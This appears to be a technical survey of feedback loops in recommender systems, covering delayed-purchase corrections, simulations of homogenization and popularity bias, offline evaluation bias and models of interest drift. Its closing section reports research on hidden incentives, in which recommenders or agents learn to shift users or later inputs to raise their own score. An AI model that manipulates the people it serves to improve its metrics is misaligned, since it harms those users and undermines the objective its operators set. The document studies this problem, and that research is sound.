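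A low learning rate reduces the effect of such swings because each batch then moves the weights only slightly. If the operator trains continuously, as with Monolith, sending weights to the serving model more often does not make training noisier, but users do get recommendations from weights that later data would have corrected. Sima and colleagues warn that updates based on seconds or minutes of data can be noisy enough to make the serving model less accurate.

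Even a day's data can be too unstable for a model update. *Trinity* (2026) describes a recommender for new users whose behaviour changes quickly. Some daily updates could make its live performance worse, so its developers compare each new model with the one in use and sometimes keep the old one.

Small batches also favour popular items. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *WeightRec*, point out that most examples in a new batch involve popular items, so training on it teaches the model little about new and rare ones. They had a language model inspect a recommender and write changes to its weights, such as adjusting the embeddings of all new items. They kept only the changes that improved predictions on later data. After three rounds of updates, this method scored 25% higher on average than ordinary training on each batch, on a standard measure of how high the correct item ranks in the top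 ten.

Huang and colleagues insist on testing updates on later data because testing on the data that produced an update can make it look more accurate than it is, and this applies to any fast loop. Suppose a new item's embedding is the average of the embeddings of the two users who chose it. Testing the update on those two users would make it look accurate because each contributed half of the item's embedding, but the next user contributed nothing to it and may be a much poorer match.

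Network capacity also limits how often a system can update. In one of Yu and colleagues' tests with a 50-terabyte model, sending all changed parameters every five minutes took more than 60 minutes of transfer time per hour, so the updates would have fallen steadily further behind.

### Late purchases recorded as refusals

The most systematic error from a short wait comes from people who respond late. Suppose 10,000 people click on an advert and 200 of them eventually buy the product, a true purchase rate of 2%. If 60% of the buyers do so within an hour, a loop that labels each click after an hour records 120 purchases and 9,880 non-purchases, and the model learns a rate of 1.2%.

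Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *TWICE*, who work at Kuaishou, write the relation as

*p*<sub>o</sub> = *p*<sub>v</sub> × *F*(*o*),

where *p*<sub>o</sub> is the purchase rate within the short waiting time *o*, *p*<sub>v</sub> is the rate within the full period that the business cares about, and *F*(*o*) is the share of those eventual purchases that arrive by time *o*. Here that is 1.2% = 2% × 60%. The short-term data alone cannot reveal whether few people want the product or many people are taking their time, since 4% × 30% also gives 1.2%.

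Without a correction, a fast loop favours whatever people respond to quickly, which can put products in the wrong order. Suppose 2% of people who click on a sofa buy it, but only 30% of the buyers do so within an hour. For a phone case, the purchase rate is 1%, and 90% of buyers decide within the hour. A one-hour loop learns purchase rates of 0.6% for the sofa and 0.9% for the phone case, so it ranks the phone case higher, although people who click on the sofa are twice as likely to buy eventually.

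Waiting longer reduces this error, but the wait may have to be very long. Ktena and colleagues waited up to nine hours for a response to get reliable labels for evaluating their models, which would be far too long for training at Twitter.

### Correcting for late responses

Ktena and colleagues train without waiting to see whether users click. Their system records each advert as ignored as soon as it appears and trains on that record. If the user clicks, even hours later, it trains on the same exposure again, this time as a click. Every click is therefore counted, but each clicked advert has also been counted once as ignored. If 20 of 100 people click, the data contain 100 ignored adverts and 20 clicks, so the model learns a click rate of 20/120, or 16.7%, instead of 20%. In general, when the true rate is *p*, the model learns *b* = *p*/(1 + *p*).

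One correction, fake negative calibration, leaves the training unchanged and converts each prediction *b* afterwards to *p* = *b*/(1 − *b*). In the example, 0.167/0.833 gives 20%. Another, fake negative weighting, changes how much each record counts in training. A click gets a weight of 1 + *p* and a refusal gets (1 − *p*)(1 + *p*), using the model's current prediction for *p*. The 20 clicks then count as 24 and the 100 refusals as 96, so the model learns a click rate of 24/120, which is again 20%.

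The Twitter team also tried a method called positive-unlabeled loss. When a click arrives, the method takes a training step that reverses the effect of the refusal recorded earlier. In offline tests with the team's larger model, all three methods performed almost equally well and better than training without a correction.

Results differed in a week-long live test, in which each method served 1% of traffic and the system delivered new weights every ten minutes. Compared with the uncorrected model, weighting and calibration each raised revenue per thousand advert requests by about 55% and click-through by 23%. The positive-unlabeled model diverged after two days. This method had already done worst in offline tests with a simpler model on public Criteo data, where its results varied from run to run.

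The 55% figure may overstate the benefit of a full launch, because the test ignored advertisers' budgets. It is also weak evidence about feedback loops, because each test model served so little traffic that the existing production model had chosen most of the adverts the test models trained on.

Adding late responses to the data also removes most of the error in the one-hour example. Once the 80 late purchases arrive, the data contain 200 purchases and 9,880 refusals, which gives a rate of 1.98%. But a product that launched an hour ago has no late purchases yet, so its rate still looks like 1.2%. The correction therefore does little at first for new items, which are a main reason for updating quickly.

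A system has to predict how many late purchases are still to come if it is to correct the rate before they arrive. Li and colleagues use a model in which one part predicts whether someone who clicks will buy within 30 days, and another predicts how long buyers take. The first part trains on each click after an hour, and later purchases train only the second part. If the model estimates that 60% of buyers buy within the hour, it can infer a 30-day rate of 2% from an observed rate of 1.2%, even for a new advert.

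Estimating the delays is hard because each day's purchases come from several days of clicks. Suppose half of all buyers purchase on the day they click and half on the next day. If yesterday's clicks led to 100 purchases in all and today's will lead to 200, then today's sales consist of 100 same-day purchases and 50 next-day ones, and two-thirds of buyers appear to purchase on the day they click. Li and colleagues correct for this by comparing the purchases with the number that the model predicted from each earlier period's clicks.

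They tested the method on a public Criteo log of purchases, against a model that trained on uncorrected one-hour labels and an ideal one that was given every final outcome immediately. The uncorrected model had an AUC of 83.53% and the ideal one 84.26%. The new method reached 84.13%, closing 82% of the gap. The best earlier method closed 57%, and a well-known method from 2014 closed 18%.

Li and colleagues also varied the wait before labeling from 1 to 24 hours. The earlier methods improved with a longer wait, but the new one stayed ahead and closed about 90% of the gap in prediction error at every setting. An operator who can estimate delays this well gains little accuracy by waiting longer.

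In an eight-day live test on 10% of the traffic in Kuaishou's advertising system, the new method raised purchases and other conversions by 2.1% and revenue by 1.9%. The new model predicted 99.0% of the conversions that occurred, compared with 96.1% for the previous model, which already had a simpler correction. Li and colleagues waited for the full 30-day window to end before calculating these results. The new method increased the time to prepare and train each hourly update from 24 to 29 minutes, which limits how much Kuaishou could shorten the interval without changing the pipeline.

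Refunds also arrive late, but they have the opposite effect to late purchases, making a product look better than it is until they are counted. If 2% of people who click buy the product and a quarter of the buyers later return it, the rate of purchases that customers keep is 1.5%. A one-hour loop that has seen no refunds and is still missing some purchases estimates 1.2%. Correcting only for the late purchases raises the estimate to 2%, which is further from 1.5% than the uncorrected figure.

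Luo and colleagues, at Xiamen University and Alibaba, therefore predict purchases and refunds separately and multiply the purchase rate by the share of buyers who keep the product. They published a dataset of clicks, purchases and refunds from Taobao and compared this approach with predicting kept purchases directly. In an early test with a simple correction for delays, the direct model overestimated kept purchases by 24%, and the two-part model by 4%. Their full method uses separate waiting periods and weights for late purchases and late refunds. If every purchase arrives after the waiting period, the purchase weights are the same as those Ktena and colleagues used at Twitter.

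## Separating users' preferences from the recommender's influence in the data

Corrections for late purchases and refunds help a model learn what people did with the items it showed them. They don't remove algorithmic confounding, because the corrected data still doesn't show what those people would have done with items they never saw or saw only far down a list.

Researchers can't observe users' true preferences on a live platform, so they can't measure how far the log departs from them. Most therefore study algorithmic confounding in simulations, where they set the preferences themselves and can compare what simulated users choose with what would have suited those users best.

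### A simulated platform with fixed tastes

Much of the later work builds on a simulation by Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*. Each simulated user has a fixed utility for each item, a number between 0 and 1 that represents how much the user would gain from it. This utility has two parts:

*V* = *P* + *Q*,

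where *P* is the part the user can judge before choosing, for example from a title and a picture, and *Q* is the part the user discovers only afterwards. The platform knows neither. On average *P* makes up 98% of the total, so these users are seldom wrong about what they will like.

The recommender influences users' choices mainly through the order of its list. A user chooses the video with the highest value of *P* × *n*<sup>−0.8</sup>, where *P* is the video's known utility and *n* is its position. This multiplies the known utility of the second video by 0.57 and that of the tenth by 0.16. If the known utility is 0.3 for the top video and 0.5 for the second, the second counts for only 0.5 × 0.57 = 0.29. The user therefore picks the top video, and the log records a choice of the one they like less.

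The simulated community has 100 users, and ten new items arrive at each step. Each user chooses one item per step and never chooses the same item twice. The system mixes new items into the recommendations to represent what people find without the recommender's help. Chaney and colleagues averaged their results over ten runs with different random seeds.

They compared six recommenders:

- Popularity ranks items by how many users have chosen them.
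- Content filtering matches the attributes of items to a profile of each user's interests.
- Matrix factorization scores an item by the inner product of the user's and the item's embeddings, which it learns from past choices.
- Social filtering relies on what a user's connections chose.
- The random recommender puts items in random order.
- The ideal recommender ranks items by their true utility, which is possible only in a simulation.

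People with similar tastes would choose many of the same items even if every recommendation were perfect. The ideal recommender provides a baseline for this overlap, and only overlap above that baseline counts as homogenization.

### Measuring overlap and concentration

Chaney and colleagues use the Jaccard index to measure how similar two users' choices are. The index is the number of items both users chose divided by the number at least one of them chose, so it ranges from 0 for no shared items to 1 for identical histories. If one viewer watched videos A, B, C and D and another watched C, D, E and F, they share two of six videos, and the index is 0.33.

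The homogenization calculation pairs each user with the most similar user according to the recommender's own model. It then averages the index over all the pairs and compares that average with the index for the same users under ideal recommendations.

A second measure, the Gini coefficient, describes how unequally choices are spread over items. With *n* items sorted from least to most chosen, and *x<sub>i</sub>* as the number of times users chose item *i*, it is

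*G* = Σ(2*i* − *n* − 1)*x<sub>i</sub>* / (*n* Σ*x<sub>i</sub>*).

Suppose four videos have 1, 1, 2 and 6 watches. The numerator is −3 × 1 − 1 × 1 + 1 × 2 + 3 × 6 = 16, the denominator is 4 × 10 = 40, and the coefficient is 0.4. The coefficient would be 0 if all four videos had the same number of watches and 0.75 if one video had all ten. That maximum approaches 1 as the number of videos grows.

The two measures can lead to different conclusions about the same system. In the simulation, matrix factorization and content filtering made users alike to a similar degree, but matrix factorization concentrated choices on fewer items.

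### Training once and training at every step

Chaney and colleagues ran the simulation in two ways. With single training, users chose from new items in random order for 50 steps. The recommenders then trained once on those choices and made recommendations for another 50 steps. With repeated training, the random-order period lasted ten steps, and the recommenders retrained at each of the remaining 90 steps on all the choices so far.

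After a single training, similar users' choices overlapped slightly more than they would have under ideal recommendations, but the excess soon faded. With repeated training, the excess kept growing for every recommender except the random one, without a matching gain in users' utility. When Chaney and colleagues paired users at random instead, repeated training also produced more overlap than ideal recommendations. Recommending by popularity had the largest effect and content filtering the smallest.

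The users who lost the most utility compared with the ideal platform tended to overlap most with their nearest neighbour. Chaney and colleagues suggest that a model that represents each user with only a few numbers captures unusual tastes badly and steers people who have them towards other people's choices. The correlation is consistent with this explanation but doesn't establish it.

Users' tastes never change in this simulation, so all of the extra overlap comes from what the system shows them and then learns from. A recommender can therefore make people's behaviour more alike without changing their tastes.

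The contrast between the two versions may look like evidence that frequent retraining does harm. But they differ in much more than frequency:

| | Single training | Repeated training |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up steps | 50 | 10 |
| Steps with recommendations | 50 | 90 |
| Choices in the training data | 5,000 | 1,000 at first, 9,900 by the end |
| Share of those choices made under recommendations | None | None at first, about 90% by the end |
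| Items the model can recommend | 500 from the start-up period | All items so far |

The simulation compares a model that trains once, and so never learns from user choices it influenced, with one that trains mostly on such choices. This comparison is good evidence that the feedback loop matters. But a model retrained every 30 steps would also learn from choices it influenced, and Chaney and colleagues did not test whether it would do less harm than one retrained every step.

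The fading after a single training may also occur because users never choose the same item twice, so they gradually exhaust the best of the 500 old items and turn to new ones, which the model cannot rank.

To isolate the effect of the update interval, a researcher could give every version the same start-up data and the same 90 steps of recommendations, but retrain each at a different interval of 1, 5, 15 or 45 steps.

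### Repeating the experiment

Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues (2021) introduced an open-source simulation tool in *T-RECS* and used it to repeat the experiment, with 400 runs per recommender. They worked from the published description, without the original code. Their numbers differed somewhat from the originals, but the broad pattern was the same. Homogenization was much greater with repeated training, and after a single training it usually rose at first and then fell or rose more slowly.

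The description left several details open, such as whether a new item that the system mixed into the lists at one step could appear again later. The team tried many possible versions and chose the one whose results were closest to the original, so the agreement between the two isn't fully independent confirmation.

The same Princeton group describes a larger problem in a separate paper, *Simulation as Experiment* (Winecoff, Sun and colleagues, 2021). They had at first misread the definition of homogenization and paired users by their true preferences instead of by how the model represented them, a difference of one line of code. With the mistaken pairs, matrix factorization and content filtering made users less alike than ideal recommendations did, which reverses the original conclusion.

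The model's representation of users probably matters so much because it depends on what they chose. If 100 people with identical tastes chose at random, some pairs would share more choices than others by chance, and a model trained on those choices would treat those pairs as the most similar. Measuring only those pairs would show high overlap even if the recommender had no effect. A model trained repeatedly can form new pairs of this kind at every step, while a model trained once forms them only once. Some of the growing gap between the two versions may therefore come from how it is measured.

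The result for random pairs doesn't have this weakness, because the model doesn't affect who is paired. It is therefore more reliable evidence that the simulated recommenders made people's choices more alike. But Chaney and colleagues report it only for repeated training, so it can't show whether training more often made the effect larger.

### Popular items become more popular

Recommenders may also increase the share of attention that goes to already popular items. Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, simulated this with a million ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 users of the film site MovieLens. In each round, a recommender gave every user a list of films, and the user picked one, with films near the top more likely to be picked. The simulation then added the pick and an estimated rating to the data and retrained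 the recommender.

They ran 20 rounds with each of three recommenders. With all three, the recommended films became more popular on average, and fewer different films appeared across all users' lists. Average popularity grew most steeply with BPR, a method that learns to rank the films a person has rated above those the person hasn't.

A short formula describes how the data change in each round. Let *P* be the average popularity of the films in the data, θ the amount by which recommended films exceed that average, *D* the number of records and *K* the number that the round adds. The new average is

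*P* + *K*θ/(*D* + *K*).

Suppose the data contain 1,000,000 ratings, the average rating belongs to a film with 1,000 ratings, and the average recommended film has 1,300, so θ is 300. If 6,000 people each add one rating, the average of 1,000 rises by only 1.8. But the next round starts from the higher average, so the increases add up as long as θ stays positive. Mansoury and colleagues assume in the formula that θ stays positive, and the simulation provides evidence that it did, at least for these three recommenders.

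The same formula roughly shows how much the number of updates matters. If θ stays at 300, 20 rounds of 6,000 ratings raise the average by about 34, while a single round of 120,000 raises it by about 32. Retraining 20 times instead of once on the same amount of new data therefore makes little difference, unless frequent retraining also changes θ, which the experiment did not test.

Amplification affected women more than men. Women made up 28% of the users and gave 25% of the ratings. Over the 20 rounds, the mix of genres in their profiles moved further from its starting point than men's did, and it moved towards the population average, which mostly reflected men's ratings. Mansoury and colleagues point out that only the recorded profiles changed, not users' intrinsic preferences. However, their simulated users add films only from the recommender's lists, while real viewers also find films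 through friends or by searching, which might have slowed the change.

A more direct test of the loop has to compare a recommender that trains on its own results with one that doesn't. *Evolution of Popularity Bias* (Zhu et al., 2022) makes this comparison with 1,000 simulated users based on MovieLens and another 1,000 based on the Ciao dataset. Users saw 20 items per visit, and the system retrained after every 50 visits, over a total of 40,000 visits.

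A film that more people like should get more clicks, so Zhu and colleagues divide each item's clicks by the number of users who would like it. A film that 500 people would like and 250 have clicked on has reached half of its audience, while one that 20 people would like and two have clicked on has reached a tenth. Their measure of bias is a variant of the Gini coefficient that is positive when items with larger audiences reach a larger share of those audiences.

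When a matrix factorization model trained on clicks from its own recommendations, this bias quickly rose almost to that of a system that ranks items purely by popularity. To break the loop, Zhu and colleagues showed random lists to 50 users after every 50 visits and trained the model only on clicks from those lists. The bias still increased, but much more slowly.

Both versions retrained on the same schedule, so the difference comes from the data, not the update interval. However, people like few of the items in a random list, so the model without the loop had far fewer clicks to learn from. In separate tests, Zhu and colleagues found that bias first rose and then fell as the training data became denser. Some of the gap between the two versions may therefore reflect the amount of data, and training both on the same number of clicks would show how much.

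### Narrowing without a recommender

Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) ran a more recent simulation in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, starting from six months of real purchases by 1,021 Amazon customers and real listening histories from 366 users of the music service Last.fm. They then simulated 24 monthly rounds, retraining the recommender after each one, and repeated this for eight different recommenders.

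They also varied the adoption rate, the probability that a user picks from the recommender's list of 20 items instead of choosing independently. It ranged from 0, where everyone ignores the recommender, to 1, where everyone always follows it.

Barlacchi and colleagues calculated a Gini coefficient over the items each user had consumed, treating a higher coefficient as lower individual diversity. At the end of the two years, Last.fm users who followed recommendations more often had clearly more diverse histories. On Amazon the effect was weaker and varied by recommender. But when they held the adoption rate constant and followed each group over time, individual diversity fell throughout the two years.

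In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) compared adoption rates without following individual diversity over time, and concluded that the feedback loop broadens what individuals buy. In the 2026 version of the work, they call that gain illusory and conclude that the loop gradually narrows what individuals buy.

The second conclusion is too strong. Barlacchi and colleagues report that diversity declined steadily, along similar paths, at every adoption rate they tested, including zero. At zero, no recommendation affects any purchase, so the recommender cannot have caused that decline.

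A more likely cause is how the simulated users choose items without recommendations. Of the items they consider, 40% are generally popular, 40% are things they have often consumed before, and 20% are new to them. The simulation keeps updating these sets, so a simulated user who buys coffee this month is more likely to consider coffee next month. This creates a feedback loop, based on habit and popularity, that the recommender isn't responsible for. Real shoppers may well behave the same way.

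The measure may also exaggerate the narrowing, because it covers only items a person has already consumed. Someone who has bought coffee and soap five times each has a coefficient of 0, the most diverse score possible. If that person then tries three new products once each, the coefficient rises to 0.37, which counts as less diverse even though the history now includes five products instead of two.

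The recommender's own effect is the difference in outcomes between adoption rates at the same point in time. On Last.fm, higher adoption increased individual diversity. Among the Amazon customers as a group, it mostly reduced diversity. With a recommender called SpectralCF, the Gini coefficient across all items was 0.71 at zero adoption and 0.95 at full adoption, so purchases became far more concentrated. With three of the eight recommenders, the average Jaccard index between customers more than doubled. On Last.fm, where users choose from a larger and more varied catalogue, the index rose by about 15% at most, and it fell slightly with a method that recommends items similar to a user's past choices.

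The models differed even more in the 2025 simulation. Under full adoption, one recommender raised the similarity between Amazon customers by up to 110% and another reduced it by up to 33%, although both retrained every month on the same initial data. An operator who knows only the update interval therefore can't tell whether a loop will make users more alike. Barlacchi and colleagues expected the frequency of retraining to matter too and left testing this for later work, but the 2026 simulation again used only a monthly schedule.

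### Why tests on logged data favour the existing recommender

Confounded data also distort the tests that operators use to choose their next model, because models score higher if they recommend what the old system showed most. Suppose a film service shows film A to 900 people and film B to 100, and half of each group watches. The log contains 450 watches of A and 50 of B. A common test hides one of these watches and checks whether a new model would have recommended that film. A model that recommends A to everyone scores 90%, and one that recommends B to everyone scores 10%, although people like the films equally.

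Dividing watches by exposures would correct this, but researchers who depend on public data often can't. Jadidinejad, Macdonald and Ounis (2021), in *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems*, note that no public dataset contains enough information to tell which choices came from recommendations.

This bias can be large on a real platform. In *Study of a bias in the offline evaluation of a recommendation algorithm*, de Myttenaere, Golden and colleagues (2015) examined Viadeo, a professional network that suggested skills for users to add to their profiles. They tested two recommenders that each gave every user the same five skills. One used the skills Viadeo recommended most often over 160 days, and the other used common skills Viadeo never recommended in that time. For each test, they hid a skill from a user's profile and checked whether it was among the five.

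Over time, the score of the list that matched Viadeo's recommendations rose by more than 25%, while the score of the other list fell by 33%, although neither list had changed. Viadeo had run two recommendation campaigns, and users had added the skills it suggested, which made those skills easier to predict. A company that tracked such a score after launching a recommender could easily mistake a rise for the recommender getting better at identifying what users want.

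A few items can change which model scores higher. On MovieLens data, Jadidinejad and colleagues compared BPR with a form of matrix factorization, using a standard measure of ranking quality on which 1 is perfect. BPR scored higher overall, at 0.373 to 0.369. They then split the test ratings by how likely the site's recommender was to have shown each film. On 99% of the ratings, matrix factorization scored higher, at 0.350 to 0.339. BPR's overall lead came from the other 1%, which were ratings of four heavily exposed films. On those ratings, BPR scored 0.695 and matrix factorization scored 0.418.

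That result alone doesn't prove that matrix factorization serves users better. For a stronger test, Jadidinejad and colleagues used two datasets, one of songs and one of coats, in which people had also rated randomly chosen items. They ranked 104 models and model variants by their scores on these random items, which the existing recommender could not have selected. They then ranked the models on the ordinary ratings twice, first with the standard test and then by scoring heavily and lightly exposed items separately and weighting each group by its size. The second ranking agreed better with the random-item ranking, with a correlation 14% higher for the songs and 40% higher for the coats.

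This problem also affects some of the simulations above. MovieLens has its own recommender, and *Our Model Achieves Excellent Performance on MovieLens* (2023) reports experiments in which the way the site collects ratings helps certain models score well. Mansoury and colleagues started from these ratings, so whatever influence the site had on them carried over to the simulated users. Zhu and colleagues also filled in the missing ratings with matrix factorization, then treated the result as users' true tastes. Their main recommender also used matrix factorization, which may have made those tastes unusually easy for it to learn.

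In a fast loop, a model is tested on data shaped by a very similar model. If an operator delivers new weights every ten minutes and checks them on the last hour of clicks, a nearly identical model chose what those users saw. Testing on later data, as Huang and colleagues recommend, can catch overfitting to the latest batch, but it doesn't remove this bias because the current recommender also shapes the later data. A small sample of randomly chosen exposures would give a fairer comparison.

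Even a fair test can favour the wrong model if it covers only one round of training. Ohsaka and Togashi (2023), in *Curse of "Low" Dimensionality in Recommender Systems*, repeatedly trained models on the responses to their own recommendations and varied the length of the embeddings. With MovieLens data, models with embeddings of 128 or 256 numbers did worse than those with 64 in the first round, but better in every later one. In a similar test with songs, the model with the shortest embeddings found a reasonable number of songs that users liked, but they came from a small part of the catalogue, so it learned little about the rest. Ohsaka and Togashi point out that academic tests usually simulate only the first round.

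## Checking whether users' interests and creators' output shift

In the simulation by Chaney and colleagues, people's choices grew more alike although their tastes never changed. On a real platform, tastes may change too. Someone who sees a bicycle-repair video every day may come to love the subject or get sick of it, and creators may produce more of whatever ranks well. A click log doesn't directly record either change. If a viewer starts clicking on more repair videos, the viewer may like them more, or the system may have become better at choosing them.

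### Interest that moves with each exposure

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) sets out a model of moving tastes from researchers at DeepMind. A user's interest in an item is a number, *μ*, which is positive if the user is interested and negative if not. Each exposure can change it:

*μ*<sub>t+1</sub> = *μ*<sub>t</sub> + *f*(*μ*<sub>t</sub>, *ξ*<sub>t</sub>),

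where *t* counts exposures, *ξ* is random noise, and *f* is a rule for how the user reacts.

Jiang and colleagues separate the user's reactions from the system's choices by starting with a system that has only one item and shows it forever. This system makes no choices, so any change in interest comes from the user's reaction to repetition. They call this the echo chamber effect, and use the term "filter bubble" for the system's selection of a few items from many.

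A user's interest is weakly degenerate if its distance from the starting point exceeds every bound at some time, even if it keeps coming back in between (lim sup |*μ*<sub>t</sub> − *μ*<sub>0</sub>| = ∞). It is strongly degenerate if the distance eventually exceeds every bound and stays above it (lim |*μ*<sub>t</sub> − *μ*<sub>0</sub>| = ∞). Each condition must hold with probability 1.

Jiang and colleagues prove a theorem for each. Let *F*(*μ*, *x*) be the probability that the next step is *x* or less when interest is *μ*. Interest is weakly degenerate if *F* is continuous at (*μ*, 0) for every *μ* and there is some level *μ*° such that

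*F*(*μ*, 0) < 1 for all *μ* ≥ *μ*°, and *F*(*μ*, 0) > 0 for all *μ* ≤ *μ*°.

The next exposure always has some chance of raising interest that is above the level and of lowering interest that is below it. The theorem for strong degeneracy also requires that no single step be larger than some constant *c*, and that the average step be greater than some positive *ε* when interest is high enough and less than −*ε* when it is low enough. High interest then tends to grow, and strong dislike tends to deepen.

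The conditions for weak degeneracy are easy to meet. Suppose each exposure raised or lowered a user's interest by 0.01 based on a coin toss, regardless of the item or what the user thought of it. This process would meet the conditions even though it doesn't reinforce anything.

### A click that raises interest, and one that lowers it

For their simulations, Jiang and colleagues chose a specific rule. A click changes interest in the item by *d*, and an exposure without a click changes it by −*d*. The probability of a click is *p* = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*μ*</sup>), so the average change is

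*d* × *p* − *d* × (1 − *p*) = *d* × tanh(*μ*/2).

At *d* = 0.01 and an interest of 1, the user clicks 73.1% of the time, and interest rises by about 0.0046 per exposure. The rise speeds up as interest grows. At the average rate, interest takes about 280 exposures to go from 1 to 3, where the user clicks 95% of the time.

The same rule also deepens dislike, and when interest in an item starts near zero, its direction depends on chance. With *d* = 0.01, interest that starts at 0.1 has about an 84% chance of running away upwards and a 16% chance of running away downwards. Two people with the same mild interest in bicycle repair could end up at opposite extremes after seeing the same videos.

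Jiang and colleagues draw *d* for each item at random between −0.01 and 0.01, so about half the items have a negative *d*. For those items, clicking lowers interest and not clicking raises it, as when someone tires of a subject but wants it again after a break. At *d* = −0.01 and an interest of 1, interest falls by 0.0046 per exposure on average, and at −1 it rises by the same amount. Interest therefore stays near zero. About 95% of the time it is between −0.2 and 0.2, where the user clicks on 45% to 55% of exposures.

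Jiang and colleagues nevertheless state that, by their theorem on strong degeneracy, interest in every item goes to plus or minus infinity. This is wrong for items with a negative *d*, because the theorem requires high interest to keep growing on average, and for these items it shrinks. It is also wrong for any item the system stops showing.

The theorem on weak degeneracy covers a negative *d*, since each exposure still has some chance of moving interest either way. But starting from zero, interest would take more than 10<sup>22</sup> exposures on average to reach 1. So an interest can count as weakly degenerate even if it hardly changes in practice, and only strong degeneracy describes the runaway tastes that people worry about.

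An appendix to the paper shows the same split in a simpler rule without noise, *μ*<sub>t+1</sub> = (1 + *k*)*μ*<sub>t</sub> + *b*. If *k* is positive, interest grows exponentially from almost any starting point. If *k* is between −2 and 0, interest settles at −*b*/*k* regardless of where it started. For example, it settles at 1 when *k* = −0.1 and *b* = 0.1. Whether people's interests keep growing or settle depends on which kind of rule they follow, which can only be determined from evidence about people.

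### How fast five recommenders push interest

Jiang and colleagues next simulated one user whose starting interest in each of 100 items was between −1 and 1. At each of 5,000 steps, a recommender showed the user five items and then updated on the clicks. They divided the distance between the user's current and starting interests (the square root of the summed squared changes) by the number of steps to get the average speed at which those interests changed.

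Two of the five recommenders were bandit algorithms, which learn from clicks. They balance showing items that have done well with exploration, which means showing lower-ranked items to learn about them. In a separate test, new items kept arriving.

| Recommender | How it chooses five items | Speed with 100 items | When the number of items grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal Oracle | Largest *d*, known exactly | Fastest | Degenerates at every growth rate tested |
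| Oracle | Highest current interest, known exactly | Second | Degenerates at every growth rate tested |
| Thompson sampling | Highest random draw from its estimates of click rates | Third | Stops if growth is linear |
| UCB (upper confidence bound) | Highest estimated click rate plus a bonus for rarely shown items | Fourth | Nearly stops with slower growth |
| Random | At random | Slowest | Stops with slower growth |

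With every recommender except the random one, both the items shown and the user's top interests soon narrowed to about five items.

This ranking is partly due to the measure giving more weight to a few large changes than to many small ones. Suppose all 100 items have *d* = 0.01 and the user's interest in them is already so strong that every exposure moves it by the full 0.01. The system shows five items per step, so interests move by a total of 0.05 whichever five it picks. If it shows the same five every time, the distance grows by √5 × 0.01, or 0.022 per step. If it picks at random, interest in each item moves by an average of 0.0005 per step, and the distance grows by only √100 × 0.0005, or 0.005.

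When Jiang and colleagues added random noise to the Oracle's scores, a little noise sped up degeneration, and only larger amounts slowed it. Without noise, the Oracle tends to keep recommending items that started near the top. Small errors occasionally bring in other items, some of which have a larger *d* and eventually rank above the original top items. A small amount of exploration can therefore find the items that change a user's tastes fastest.

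Besides continuous random exploration, Jiang and colleagues recommend a pool of items that grows at least linearly. In their test, the pool after *t* steps contained 100 + 5*t*<sup>*η*</sup> items, so after 10,000 steps it held 600 items at *η* = 0.5 and 50,100 at *η* = 1. With linear growth, a system has enough new items to limit how often it shows each one, which limits how far interest in any one item can move. If the pool grows more slowly, the number of times some item is shown must grow without limit. The growing pool didn't help the two Oracles, which kept showing the items they ranked highest.

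Constant uploads may not give a video app such a supply, because the model treats items as independent, and an item can stand for a whole category. If a viewer's interest is in bicycle repair in general, showing them a thousand new repair videos exposes them to the same item a thousand more times. The remedy then requires a steady supply of new subjects, which are much harder to find than new videos.

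The model counts time in interactions, so the interests of someone who watches ten times as many videos a day drift ten times as fast in calendar time. Every recommender that learns updates after each step, and Jiang and colleagues never vary that interval. Their most relevant finding on speed is that the Oracle, whose knowledge is always current, makes interests degenerate faster than the two bandit algorithms do. But the Oracle's knowledge is also exact and it doesn't explore, so the difference can't be attributed to current knowledge alone. A cleaner test would give the Oracle the user's interests as they were 10, 100 or 1,000 steps earlier.

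In *Echo Chambers in Collaborative Filtering Based Recommendation Systems*, Noordeh, Levin and colleagues (2020) repeatedly recommended films to simulated MovieLens users and varied how many each user watched before the model was refitted, from 12 to 100. In one run with 100 films per round, the recommended films were 7% less varied by the tenth round than the users' original films. Variety fell faster from one round to the next when rounds had more films. But a round of 100 films contains about eight times as much viewing as a round of 12, and Noordeh and colleagues don't report the fall per film. Their simulated users also accept every recommendation and give exactly the rating the model predicted, so their responses can't correct the model.

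### Why drift needs no planning

The Oracle ranks items by the user's interest at that moment, as most recommenders try to do, without looking ahead. Suppose a viewer's interest is 1.0 in repair videos and 0.9 in cooking videos, *d* is 0.01 for both, and the app has room for one video at a time. The Oracle shows repair videos because they rank higher. After 100 exposures, interest in repair has risen to about 1.6, while interest in cooking is still 0.9. The viewer's near tie has become a clear preference, even though the Oracle made the correct choice for that moment each time.

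Retraining isn't necessary either. A model frozen at the start would also have shown 100 repair videos. In the simulation, updating matters when interest in a displayed item fades. A model that keeps updating replaces such items until the list contains only those whose appeal grows with exposure. A frozen model would keep showing items that users had lost interest in.

### When changing users improves the score

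A system can also learn to change its users because doing so improves its score. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, distinguish this from accidental drift. Their term "auto-induced distributional shift" covers any change in a model's inputs caused by its own outputs. In a recommender, users' interests may change, or some kinds of users may leave while others stay. If a shift toward more predictable users would make the model more accurate, there is an incentive to cause it. Krueger and colleagues call the incentive hidden if the training method doesn't respond to it and revealed if it does.

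Krueger and colleagues built simple tests to find out which training methods reveal an agent's incentive to influence later rounds. In one, an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Defecting earns half a point more in the current round but loses a point in the next. An agent that always defects averages −0.5 per round, while one that always cooperates averages 0. The agent is set to learn only from the current round's reward, so it should defect.

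With ordinary training, the agents chose current reward over future reward. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a model in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, many agents now learned to cooperate, giving up current reward for future reward, even though the reward had not changed. Agents that happened to cooperate tended to have better scores when they were compared, so they were more likely to be copied.

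More frequent selection between rival models made this failure more common. This result concerns the time between model comparisons, not the time between updates, so it isn't direct evidence about fast loops.

Failure could also occur without selection among models. In three of five runs, an agent trained with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards, settled on cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. Because the agent seldom changed its behaviour, most of its cooperative choices followed earlier cooperative choices, whose benefits made cooperating look better than it was.

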